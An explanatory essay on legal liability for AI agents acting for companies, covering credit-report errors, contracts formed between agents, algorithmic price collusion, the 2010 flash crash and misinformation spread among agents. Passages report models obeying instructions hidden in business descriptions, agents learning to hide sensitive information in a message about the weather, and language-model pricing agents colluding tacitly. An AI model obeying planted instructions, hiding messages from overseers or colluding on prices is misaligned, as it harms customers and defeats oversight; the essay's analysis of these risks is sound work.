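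In the version of the supplier's case with three mistakes, each company could have prevented the loss cheaply. The credit-data firm's agent could have searched by company number, and the sourcing firm's agent could have passed on the 62%. But a $50 phone call by the retailer would probably have caught the error wherever it came from, so the retailer is the best single company to hold strictly liable. It should then be able to recover part of the money from the other two, or they would have little reason to improve.

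### Whom the supplier should sue

The supplier should start with its contract with the retailer. A company that breaks a contract usually owes damages even if it was careful, so the supplier would not have to prove what went wrong inside any agent. If the contract let the retailer leave at any time, the retailer did not break it. If the contract required 90 days' notice and the retailer gave none, the supplier could claim about $74,000, assuming the $300,000 is the profit it expected over a year.

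For the rest, the most promising precedent is *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit agency had told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. A 17-year-old student whom the agency paid to read court filings had mistaken the bankruptcy of one of the contractor's former employees for the contractor's own. The contractor sued for defamation, and the US Supreme Court upheld an award of $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The facts are very close to the supplier's, with credit-agent-12 in the student's place.

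Courts are usually reluctant to compensate financial losses, but defamation law is an exception because it protects reputation. The sourcing firm may be a better defendant than the credit-data firm, because it repeated the bankruptcy claim but left out the warning that the match was uncertain. However, many US states protect businesses that report on credit in good faith. A defamatory statement must also reach somebody other than its subject, and no person at the retailer read this one. A court could decide that a company receives what its agent receives, just as a company receives a letter when its clerk opens it, but this is debatable.

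| Possible defendant | The supplier's best claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Breach of contract | The contract may have let it leave without a reason |
| Sourcing firm | Defamation, for repeating the bankruptcy claim without the warning | No person may have read the statement |
| Credit-data firm | Defamation, for the false match | It said the match was uncertain, and may have a good-faith defence |
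| Developers of the agents | Negligence in design or testing | Purely financial loss, and little contact with the supplier |
| Employee who asked for the reviews | None worth pursuing | She made an ordinary request and cannot pay |

If the loss came from three cautious agents that each added a safety margin, a defamation claim is also much weaker, because an overcautious estimate may not be a false statement of fact. The supplier would probably have only its contract to rely on. In its next contract, it should ask for a term requiring the retailer to phone before ending the account over a credit report, and to wait five working days for a reply.

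## Settling disputes over contracts that agents made with each other

The supplier may never get to ask for that term, because its next contract may be one that no person negotiates. Suppose it starts using a sales agent, and one night that agent agrees to sell the retailer's buying agent 10,000 lamps at $3 each instead of the usual $30. The next morning, staff at the supplier learn that it owes the retailer $300,000 worth of lamps for $30,000. They need to know whether the contract is binding and, if so, whether the supplier can get out of it.

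### Contracts that nobody read

A contract normally needs one party to offer terms and the other to accept the same terms. Courts mostly judge this agreement, sometimes called a meeting of minds, by what each side's words and conduct would have meant to a reasonable person, which made it fairly easy to deal with machines. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a leading case on contracts between programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on two English examples. In 1971 Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by having it ready to take money, and a customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 a court held insurers to policies that software had sold for them within limits the insurers had set, even if nobody at the insurer knew about the sale yet.

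In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) explicitly allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted this 1999 model statute. The term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without a person's review, from a simple pricing script to a language model. Ordinary contract law still determines what the terms are and whether a mistake excuses anyone. According to *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (Hoppe, 2026), US law attributes everything an AI agent does to a person or company, even if nobody intended it.

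The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 determines who an automated system's action is attributed to. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to whoever used the system to carry it out, and they cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists facts that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

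The supplier would therefore be bound by its agent's promise under either text, unless another rule excuses it. Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can leave out, is such a rule. The retailer could not rely on what the supplier's agent did if two things were true:

1. The supplier could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The retailer knew, or should have known, that the supplier did not expect it.

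If the retailer has paid $30 for the lamp for years, a price of $3 probably meets both conditions, while $27 probably meets neither. UNCITRAL made the article optional partly because it might interfere with national contract law, including the rules on mistake that decided the Singapore case.

### Ethereum at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, which means that it kept trading going by constantly offering to buy and sell. A program set its offers by reading prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to those prices and stopped making new offers to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing offers ran out. Then several programs reacted to one another:

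1. The exchange's software, misled by the shortage of offers, calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it. It began buying Ethereum for them at the best price available.
2. A trading firm called B2C2 had a program that based its prices on the 20 best offers on the exchange. It now found too few, so it used a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ethereum. The market price was about 0.04.
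3. B2C2's offers became the cheapest left, and the exchange's software accepted them.

B2C2 sold about 309 Ethereum for 3,093 Bitcoin in 13 trades. It would have received about 12 Bitcoin at the market price. Quoine's staff saw the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued because filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party behaved unconscionably and should have known about the mistake. But both sides had traded through programs, so it was unclear whose knowledge counted.

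Four of the five judges looked at what Maxime Boonen knew, since he was the B2C2 director who had written almost all of its software. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. They also considered anything he learned after writing the code but before the trades.

Boonen had added the fallback price to keep the program running when it had no data and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had lowered it from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and he thought it unlikely that anybody would ever pay it. The majority therefore ruled that Quoine had broken its contract. They also held that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Both programs had done what they were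 programmed to do. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the Bitcoin, which had risen sharply in value, so B2C2 had to claim damages instead.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that nobody can foresee a particular breakdown, so a test based on the programmer's foresight would hardly ever help the victims of one. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. This was easy to answer because B2C2 itself had sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6:15 the next morning. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine reverse the trades.

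The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards, and that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms. Certainty matters here because programs resell what they buy so quickly. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But under Mance's approach, a court could refuse to undo a trade if undoing it would harm an innocent buyer. His approach seems fairer when the error is obvious and still easy to correct.

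### When no programmer chose the price

The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the 10 himself. But nobody chose $3 for the supplier's agent, and the retailer's manager may only have told the buying agent to "get the best price on lamps". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind counts then. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

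If a court applied the programmer test literally, the retailer would almost always win, because the engineers who built its agent have never heard of these lamps. But the agent's log might contain the lines "$3 is probably a typing error. Accept before they correct it." If a human buyer had thought that, the retailer would probably lose the contract, and it should not get to keep the lamps just because it used a program instead.

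The majority's test covers people who run a program as well as those who write it. It would apply to a manager who saw the agent profiting from other companies' mistakes and left it running. A manager who never looked at the log would be safer, although Singapore's courts treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. Mance's test and Article 8 avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on what a reasonable party would have known. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish the state of mind behind an automated action, but left the matter to judges.

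### Whether a better agent gets a better deal

A price that is 90% too low is easy to spot, but agents may cost people more in total through deals that are only slightly bad.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of its employees each received $100 and told Claude in an interview of less than ten minutes what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled on Slack without asking anyone for approval, and one bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

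Anthropic ran three other versions for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were roughly 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

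The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Opus represented 28 people in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku represented them in the other. Of these, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, so the gap could be larger when a company tries to exploit weak agents.

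In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a larger market without real people, where up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with parking, for example. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, some models came close to the ideal result. But agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. Third offers hardly ever won, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better price.

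More choice also made the results worse. Customers using Claude Sonnet 4 got 65.4% less value from a list of 100 businesses than from a list of three. Some models paid businesses that invented awards or hid instructions for the agent in their descriptions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations.

These models are more than a year old, and newer studies suggest that the worst errors disappear as models improve. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents based on nine models bargained over supply contracts. The weakest group accepted loss-making terms in 22.4% of cases, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group never. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 models and found that the choice of agent explained two to eight times as much of the variation in bargaining behaviour as the type of opponent.

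But capable models do not necessarily negotiate well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably get better terms, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. The supplier might therefore gain more from having a person choose its opening price than from telling its agent what the retailer wants.

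### Getting out of a bad bargain

Courts do not normally cancel a contract because one side had a better negotiator, so the person who got $38 for a bike would have no remedy. The supplier could make a stronger argument about its $3 lamps.

The supplier could say that its agent had no authority to sell at $3. The law firm FKKS explains how US agency law might apply. An agent's actual authority comes from what the principal told it, so if the supplier told its agent never to go below $25, the agent had no actual authority to accept $3. But the supplier is still bound if its own conduct led the retailer to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The supplier put the agent in charge of sales, so a price limit that the retailer didn't know about may not protect the supplier.

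The supplier could instead have its agent announce that a person must confirm any discount above 10%. The retailer could not then reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to give 90%. This is also better than announcing the $25 limit, because the retailer's agent would immediately offer $25. The supplier must also object quickly, because if it knows about the price and ships the lamps anyway, a court may find that it approved the deal after the fact.

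Vague instructions can give an agent more authority than anyone meant. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to reduce transaction costs, which might route a payment through an intermediary that gets the agent's owner into trouble with regulators. A customer's permission, however, may not be enough to let an agent use an online store. In March 2026 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged in to customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. The case has since gone to an appeals court.

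Mistake is probably the supplier's best argument. Courts in many US states can cancel a contract for one party's mistake about a basic assumption if the other party had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The retailer had reason to know of the mistake if it had always paid about $30. It will reply that the supplier accepted the risk by letting software set prices. That reply is weaker if the supplier set a limit that the software ignored.

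Rules on unfair terms mostly protect consumers. Suppose a man's agent signs him up for a gym with a €500 cancellation fee. Under EU law, a court can strike out an unfair term that the consumer did not individually negotiate. If his agent haggled over the fee, the gym might argue that he had negotiated it and lost this protection. A court should reject that argument if the gym would never have changed the fee, because the agent had no influence over it even though it asked for a change. In the United States, he would usually have to show both that the process was unfair and that the term was grossly one-sided.

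### When a consumer's agent overspends

Suppose a woman gives her agent her card details and asks it to buy a suitcase for less than $150. The agent pays $400 to an honest shop, which delivers the suitcase. US payment rules mainly deal with thieves, bank errors and shops that fail to deliver, and were not made for this case.

| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used her card | She pays at most $50 | She usually pays at most $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days, and possibly much more if she waits |
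| The shop never delivered | She can dispute the charge by law | She depends mainly on the card network's own chargeback rules |
| Her agent spent more than she allowed | She probably pays, if the agent appeared to have authority | She probably pays for everything until she tells her bank to stop the agent |
| Her agent stayed within its limit but overpaid | She pays | She pays |

The third row is the least certain. Under the official commentary on the debit card rules, a consumer who gives someone her card is fully liable if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The commentary's examples are family members and co-workers, and it is unclear whether a program counts as a person. A signed payment mandate would help her, because the shop could see the $150 limit before taking the money. A chargeback, in which her bank takes the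 money back from the shop, could help if the shop had misdescribed the suitcase, but not if the suitcase was merely expensive.

She would be better off in the EU, where consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Exceptions include custom-made goods and hotel bookings for particular dates. In the United States, buyers have no general right to cancel online purchases, so she would depend on the shop's returns policy.

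A consumer's right to cancel is less useful if only her agent knows about it. If an EU seller doesn't tell her about the right, she gets up to 12 more months to use it. If the seller told her agent but the agent never told her, she might have 14 days or more than a year, depending on whether telling the agent counts as telling her. FKKS describes similar questions about notice and consent in the United States as unsettled.

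A court should require the shop to tell the customer directly about her right to cancel, which takes one email. The shop can point out that what a human agent knows usually counts as known to the principal, and that an AI agent may read 40 pages of terms that most people would skip. But the right exists so that a person can reconsider, and she can't do that if she doesn't know about it.

Businesses generally have no right to reconsider unless they write one into their contracts. Quoine had posted a notice saying it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of its contract with B2C2. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. Meanwhile, the supplier and the retailer could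 agree that either of them may cancel, within 24 hours, any sale their agents make at a price more than 30% above or below the previous one. The supplier could then cancel the lamp sale the next morning without proving what anybody knew.

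## Answering for markets in which agents react to agents

A right to cancel helps only the two parties to a sale. When many companies' agents set prices by reacting to one another, they can harm customers who never dealt with most of those companies and don't know that anything went wrong. Prices may settle well above the competitive level, or they may collapse within minutes. Both happened before companies had agents built on language models, so economists have had time to study them and regulators to respond.

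### How programs learn not to undercut each other

Suppose two shops sell similar light bulbs that cost them $1 each. The profits below follow from a formula that *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses for how customers divide between two sellers.

| What the shops charge | First shop's profit per round | Second shop's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
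| Both charge $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| The first cuts its price to $1.66 and the second stays at $1.92 | $41.17 | $20.08 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither shop can earn more by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92, 31% more. If both shops charge $1.92, either can gain $7.42 in one round by cutting its price to $1.66. But if the other then drops to $1.47 and the first has to follow, each earns $11.46 less per round than at $1.92, so one round of retaliation outweighs the gain. Two shops that expect retaliation can therefore keep the price at $1.92 without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

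In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to do this. Their programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each program kept a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from charging each possible price after each possible pair of prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had charged:

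new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q for the next round)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets the weight it gives to future profit. If a price cut brings a good round followed by several bad ones, the program's estimate for cutting falls. When the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round, the other retaliated by cutting its own price in the next round, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Both prices then rose back to the old level over several rounds.

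The programs captured between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. For the two shops, that would be about $30 to $33 per round. In the main set-up, the share fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

Training took hundreds of thousands of rounds, too many for any real shop to run. The result also depends on how the programs learn. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research showing that prices may or may not end up competitive, depending on whether a program also learns from what it would have earned at other prices. So somebody chose the learning method even when the programs arrived at the high price on their own.

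### What happened at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied local markets with two stations and found that margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. In an early version of the study, the increase was 28% and began only about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with programs slowly learning to stop undercutting each other.

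No list of adopters existed, so the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They also could not see the software's rules, and rules written by a person might have the same effect. *Who Leads and Who Collects* mentions research by Brown and MacKay showing that all sellers' prices can rise when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology. Whether the software learned its strategy matters a great deal to anyone looking for a person who intended the result, though not to the driver who pays more.

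### Language models need no training period

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models, which can set prices from the first round. Each run had two agents and 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own results, and notes it had written for itself, then chose a price. The agents could not send each other messages and were not told that their competitor was a program. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in it suggested cooperating.

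The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, 21 times each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. In this market, a monopolist earns 51% more than two competing shops.

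The agents' notes suggest why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the recorded runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. They did this from 3,024 starting points, and the agents set substantially higher prices, which is better evidence than the notes alone.

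The main runs used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, but an August 2026 update found the same pattern with GPT-5.2. The result also held when the two firms used different pricing agents and when demand was uneven or noisy. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where firms chose how much of several products to supply, other language-model agents avoided competition in a different way, by dividing the market between them.

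Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more sceptical. In their model, high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. The bulb shops show why. If one shop cuts its price and the other retaliates forever, the cut still pays if the first shop values a dollar in the next round at less than this many dollars today:

(41.17 − 33.75) ÷ (41.17 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39

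A manager who needs cash this month might instruct an agent to favour immediate profit so heavily that competition would return. Real markets also have more sellers, different software and new entrants, which should make collusion harder but do not rule it out, and some retail markets consist of just two nearby shops. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, though that does not show that these tools raise prices.

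### Why competition law asks for an agreement

Most laws against price-fixing require some kind of agreement. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, refers to a "contract, combination … or conspiracy", while EU and UK law refer to agreements and concerted practices between businesses. Two shops that watch each other and independently keep their prices high usually break none of these laws.

The traditional justification for not punishing tacit collusion is that a court could not tell the firms what to do instead. In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner argued that a firm in a market with few sellers can't sensibly ignore its rivals, so a judge would have to either order it to behave irrationally or set its prices. Courts have mostly followed Turner, though Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms can choose not to collude tacitly and that the law should punish those that do.

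In CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a post from March, the UK competition authority goes through four ways in which pricing programs could lead to collusion:

| How prices come to be high | Example | Position under UK law |
|---|---|---|
| People agree, and software carries it out | Two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, in a case from 2016 | Clearly illegal |
| Rivals share confidential data through the same software | Hotels send their booking data to one pricing service | Can be illegal even without direct contact |
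| Each firm's program reacts predictably to the others | Every program follows the leader and punishes price cuts | Illegal only if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
| Agents learn to coordinate by themselves | The agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues | The same test, which is hard to meet if the agents only see each other's prices |

Messages between agents could change the last answer. If two companies' agents write to each other and settle on a price, a court could reasonably treat that as an agreement between the companies, as it would with a sales contract. But the messages may be hard to find. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather.

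### What courts and lawmakers have done

So far, the cases concern software that several competitors share. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using confidential data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors and accept a court-appointed monitor. It would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing.

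*Gibson v. Cendyn Group* did not involve shared data. Guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same company. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, and argued only that the licences restrained trade. The court disagreed because the licences left each hotel free to set its own prices.

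California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some of these cases easier to bring. It covers "common pricing algorithms", which two or more people use and which draw on competitors' data to influence a price. It bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing somebody into adopting the price it recommends. A claimant no longer has to plead facts tending to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. The definition does not require the data to be confidential, so it might cover two shops that rent the same vendor's agent. But if the shops never conspired and nobody coerced them, their customers still have no claim.

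The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a case in March 2026 into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* (2026) reports that the European Commission is also conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing.

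When agents set prices alone, the CMA can also investigate the whole market and order changes without showing that anyone reached an understanding. It could, for example, order the bulb shops to change how their agents react to price cuts. This power is probably the best existing tool against tacit collusion, but it does not repay customers what they have already lost.

The CMA advises businesses to test how their instructions affect prices and to include explicit limits on collusion. The DRCF statement of 30 October 2026 is about personal agents, so the March post still seems to be the CMA's fullest guidance on prices set by agents. American officials also expect companies to understand their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

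Turner's argument is also weaker when agents set prices, because a court can't easily order a manager to forget what a rival charges, but a company can change a program and an authority can test it. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law ban pricing programs with certain properties, even without an agreement. For instance, a tester could drop a rival's price from $1.92 to $1.66 for one round and then restore it. The most profitable replies would be about $1.55 during the cut and $1.66 afterwards. An agent that dropped to $1.47 and stayed there would be giving up profit, probably to punish the cut.

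Testing an agent's behaviour seems more promising than regulating its instructions, because Fish and colleagues got very different prices from two innocent-looking prompts. But the tester has to know how customers respond to prices, which people will dispute outside a simulation. An agent that simply sets prices badly could also fail. So it makes more sense to use the test to require changes to an agent than to fine anyone.

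### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial regulators have more experience with the other kind of harm. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* combines the findings of staff at two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Their final findings came out on 30 September.

Investors were already nervous about the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

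The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much. They soon wanted to sell too, and with few other buyers left, they mostly traded with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

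The selling program treated this volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. A rule of selling 9% of trading volume would allow it to sell about 2,400 more contracts after 27,000 had traded, even though hardly any of those had gone to buyers who kept them. As with the book about flies, each program responded to the other's output by going further.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's systems automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and prices began to recover. Many firms' programs had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so fast. The only offers left for some shares were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used, so those shares traded for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those before the crash.

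Experts still disagree about what caused the crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) says there was "no one culprit". Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not convince everyone in the business. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's audit trail, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three days before it. This finding is compatible with the regulators' account, because an ordinary strategy can make an unusual situation worse.

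Regulators did not charge the fund company. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London whom the official findings had not mentioned. They accused him of placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

Even partial answers required a huge amount of data. For their preliminary report, the regulators analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares (Euromoney, *FX comment*, 2010). They could do so because every trade had passed through an exchange that recorded it.

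### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012 was a much simpler case for regulators. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When customers' orders arrived there, the old code kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered that the customers' orders had been filled.

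Compliance Week reports that Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them in time. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, so those servers began running the old function too.

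The SEC (2013) charged Knight with breaking the agency's market access rule by failing to have adequate safeguards, and Knight paid $12 million to settle. The SEC did not have to prove that anyone at Knight intended the trades, or work out which other traders' programs had contributed. The fine was small beside the trading loss, which nearly bankrupted the company. A competitor took Knight over the year after the loss.

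### The rules finance built

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, makes any broker that can send orders to an exchange responsible for checking its customers' orders as well as its own. The broker must control these checks itself. They must keep an order from reaching the market if it looks like an error or a duplicate, or if it exceeds a preset credit limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. If a customer's program sends a million mistaken orders, the broker can't defend itself by saying that the program belonged to someone else.

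EU rules in force since 2018 add duties for firms that trade with algorithms. Firms must test each algorithm before using it and have a "kill function" that cancels all their unfilled orders at once. Their records must identify the person or algorithm behind each trading decision. In the UK, firms must also certify that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job.

Some protections apply across the whole market. After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares whose prices move too far. In 2012 the SEC also ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders across all US stock exchanges, and firms began reporting to it in 2020. The record raised privacy concerns, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names and addresses to it, so an investigator now has to ask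 the broker for them.

These controls do not always work. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but he could dismiss it without scrolling past the first few. UK regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024. The episode is a reason to prefer limits enforced by software to warnings a person can dismiss.

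### What carries over to markets without an exchange

The most useful idea to borrow is that whoever connects a program to the market answers for everything it sends. The retailer would therefore answer for its buying agent. An investigator could then ask whether the retailer had limits, tests and a working off switch, without first having to explain why three agents dropped a sound supplier.

| Part of the financial model | Would it work for companies' agents that deal directly with each other? |
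|---|---|
| The firm with access answers for every order | Yes, if the agent's messages identify the company |
| Limits checked before an order goes out | Yes; a separate program can block large contracts or strange prices |
| Named managers | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Kill function | Only for a company's own agents |
| Tests before use | Partly; a company can test its agent alone or against copies, but not against every agent it may meet |
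| Pauses across the whole market | No, unless the agents use one marketplace |
| One record of all orders | No, unless a law or contract creates it |

A company can partly replace the market-wide pause with one of its own. A seller's program that stopped for review whenever its price rose 50% in a week would have caught the price rise of the book about flies after two rounds. But the flash crash shows that when many programs stop at once, those still running have fewer trading partners and may trade at absurd prices. A company that pauses its agent should therefore also withdraw the agent's open offers, especially those at fallback prices that nobody expects to be accepted.

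A bigger problem is that a retailer needs no licence to run a buying agent, so regulators can't threaten to bar it from the market as they can a broker. That threat gives a broker's managers a reason to take the rules seriously. A marketplace can exclude a retailer, but agents can also deal with each other by email or through a website. Outside a marketplace, the rule would depend mostly on courts making deployers pay for damage after it happens.

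Financial controls also do little about prices that stay too high. A bulb at $1.92 would pass any sensible limit. Records could help, but it matters who can see them. Since 2013 German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database, which made the study by Assad and colleagues possible. The same database lets each station's software detect a rival's price cut within minutes, and a cut that rivals can match at once wins few customers. For agents, it would be safer to give the competition authority detailed records and publish less.

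Those records should include each agent's instructions and model version as well as its prices. With these, the authority could rerun the bulb shops' agents, have one cut its price, and see what the other does.

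## Answering for stories and opinions that agents spread

Pricing agents react to one another's numbers, but agents also read one another's posts and write new ones. A false claim can then grow much as the price of the book about flies did, even if no person wrote it and no agent invented all of it. Four companies' agents on a public forum might produce one like this:

| Agent | What it reads | What it posts |
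|---|---|---|
| A | One notice of a late delivery | "Is anyone else getting late deliveries from supplier 4471?" |
| B | A's question | "Customers report late deliveries from supplier 4471." |
| C | The posts by A and B | "Several sources describe problems at supplier 4471, which may be short of cash." |
| D | All three posts | "Supplier 4471 is close to bankruptcy." |

B turned a question into a report. C counted one late delivery twice and guessed at a cause, and D repeated the guess as a fact.

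Repetition makes the claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a buyer believes that 1 supplier in 20 is in financial trouble, so the odds are 1 to 19, and that a report of trouble is twice as likely if the supplier really is in trouble. Each independent report then doubles the odds:

odds after *n* reports = (1 ÷ 19) × 2ⁿ

One report raises the probability from 5% to about 10%, and ten independent reports raise it to 98%. But if all ten posts trace back to A's question, they count as only one report, and the probability should still be about 10%.

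### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026. Its agents typically run on the OpenClaw framework. Within days they had apparently debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. News outlets around the world reported the posts as a sign that agents were developing their own culture.

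*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of the famous posts on Moltbook. The security company Wiz had found that the site's database was open to anyone, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post as any agent.

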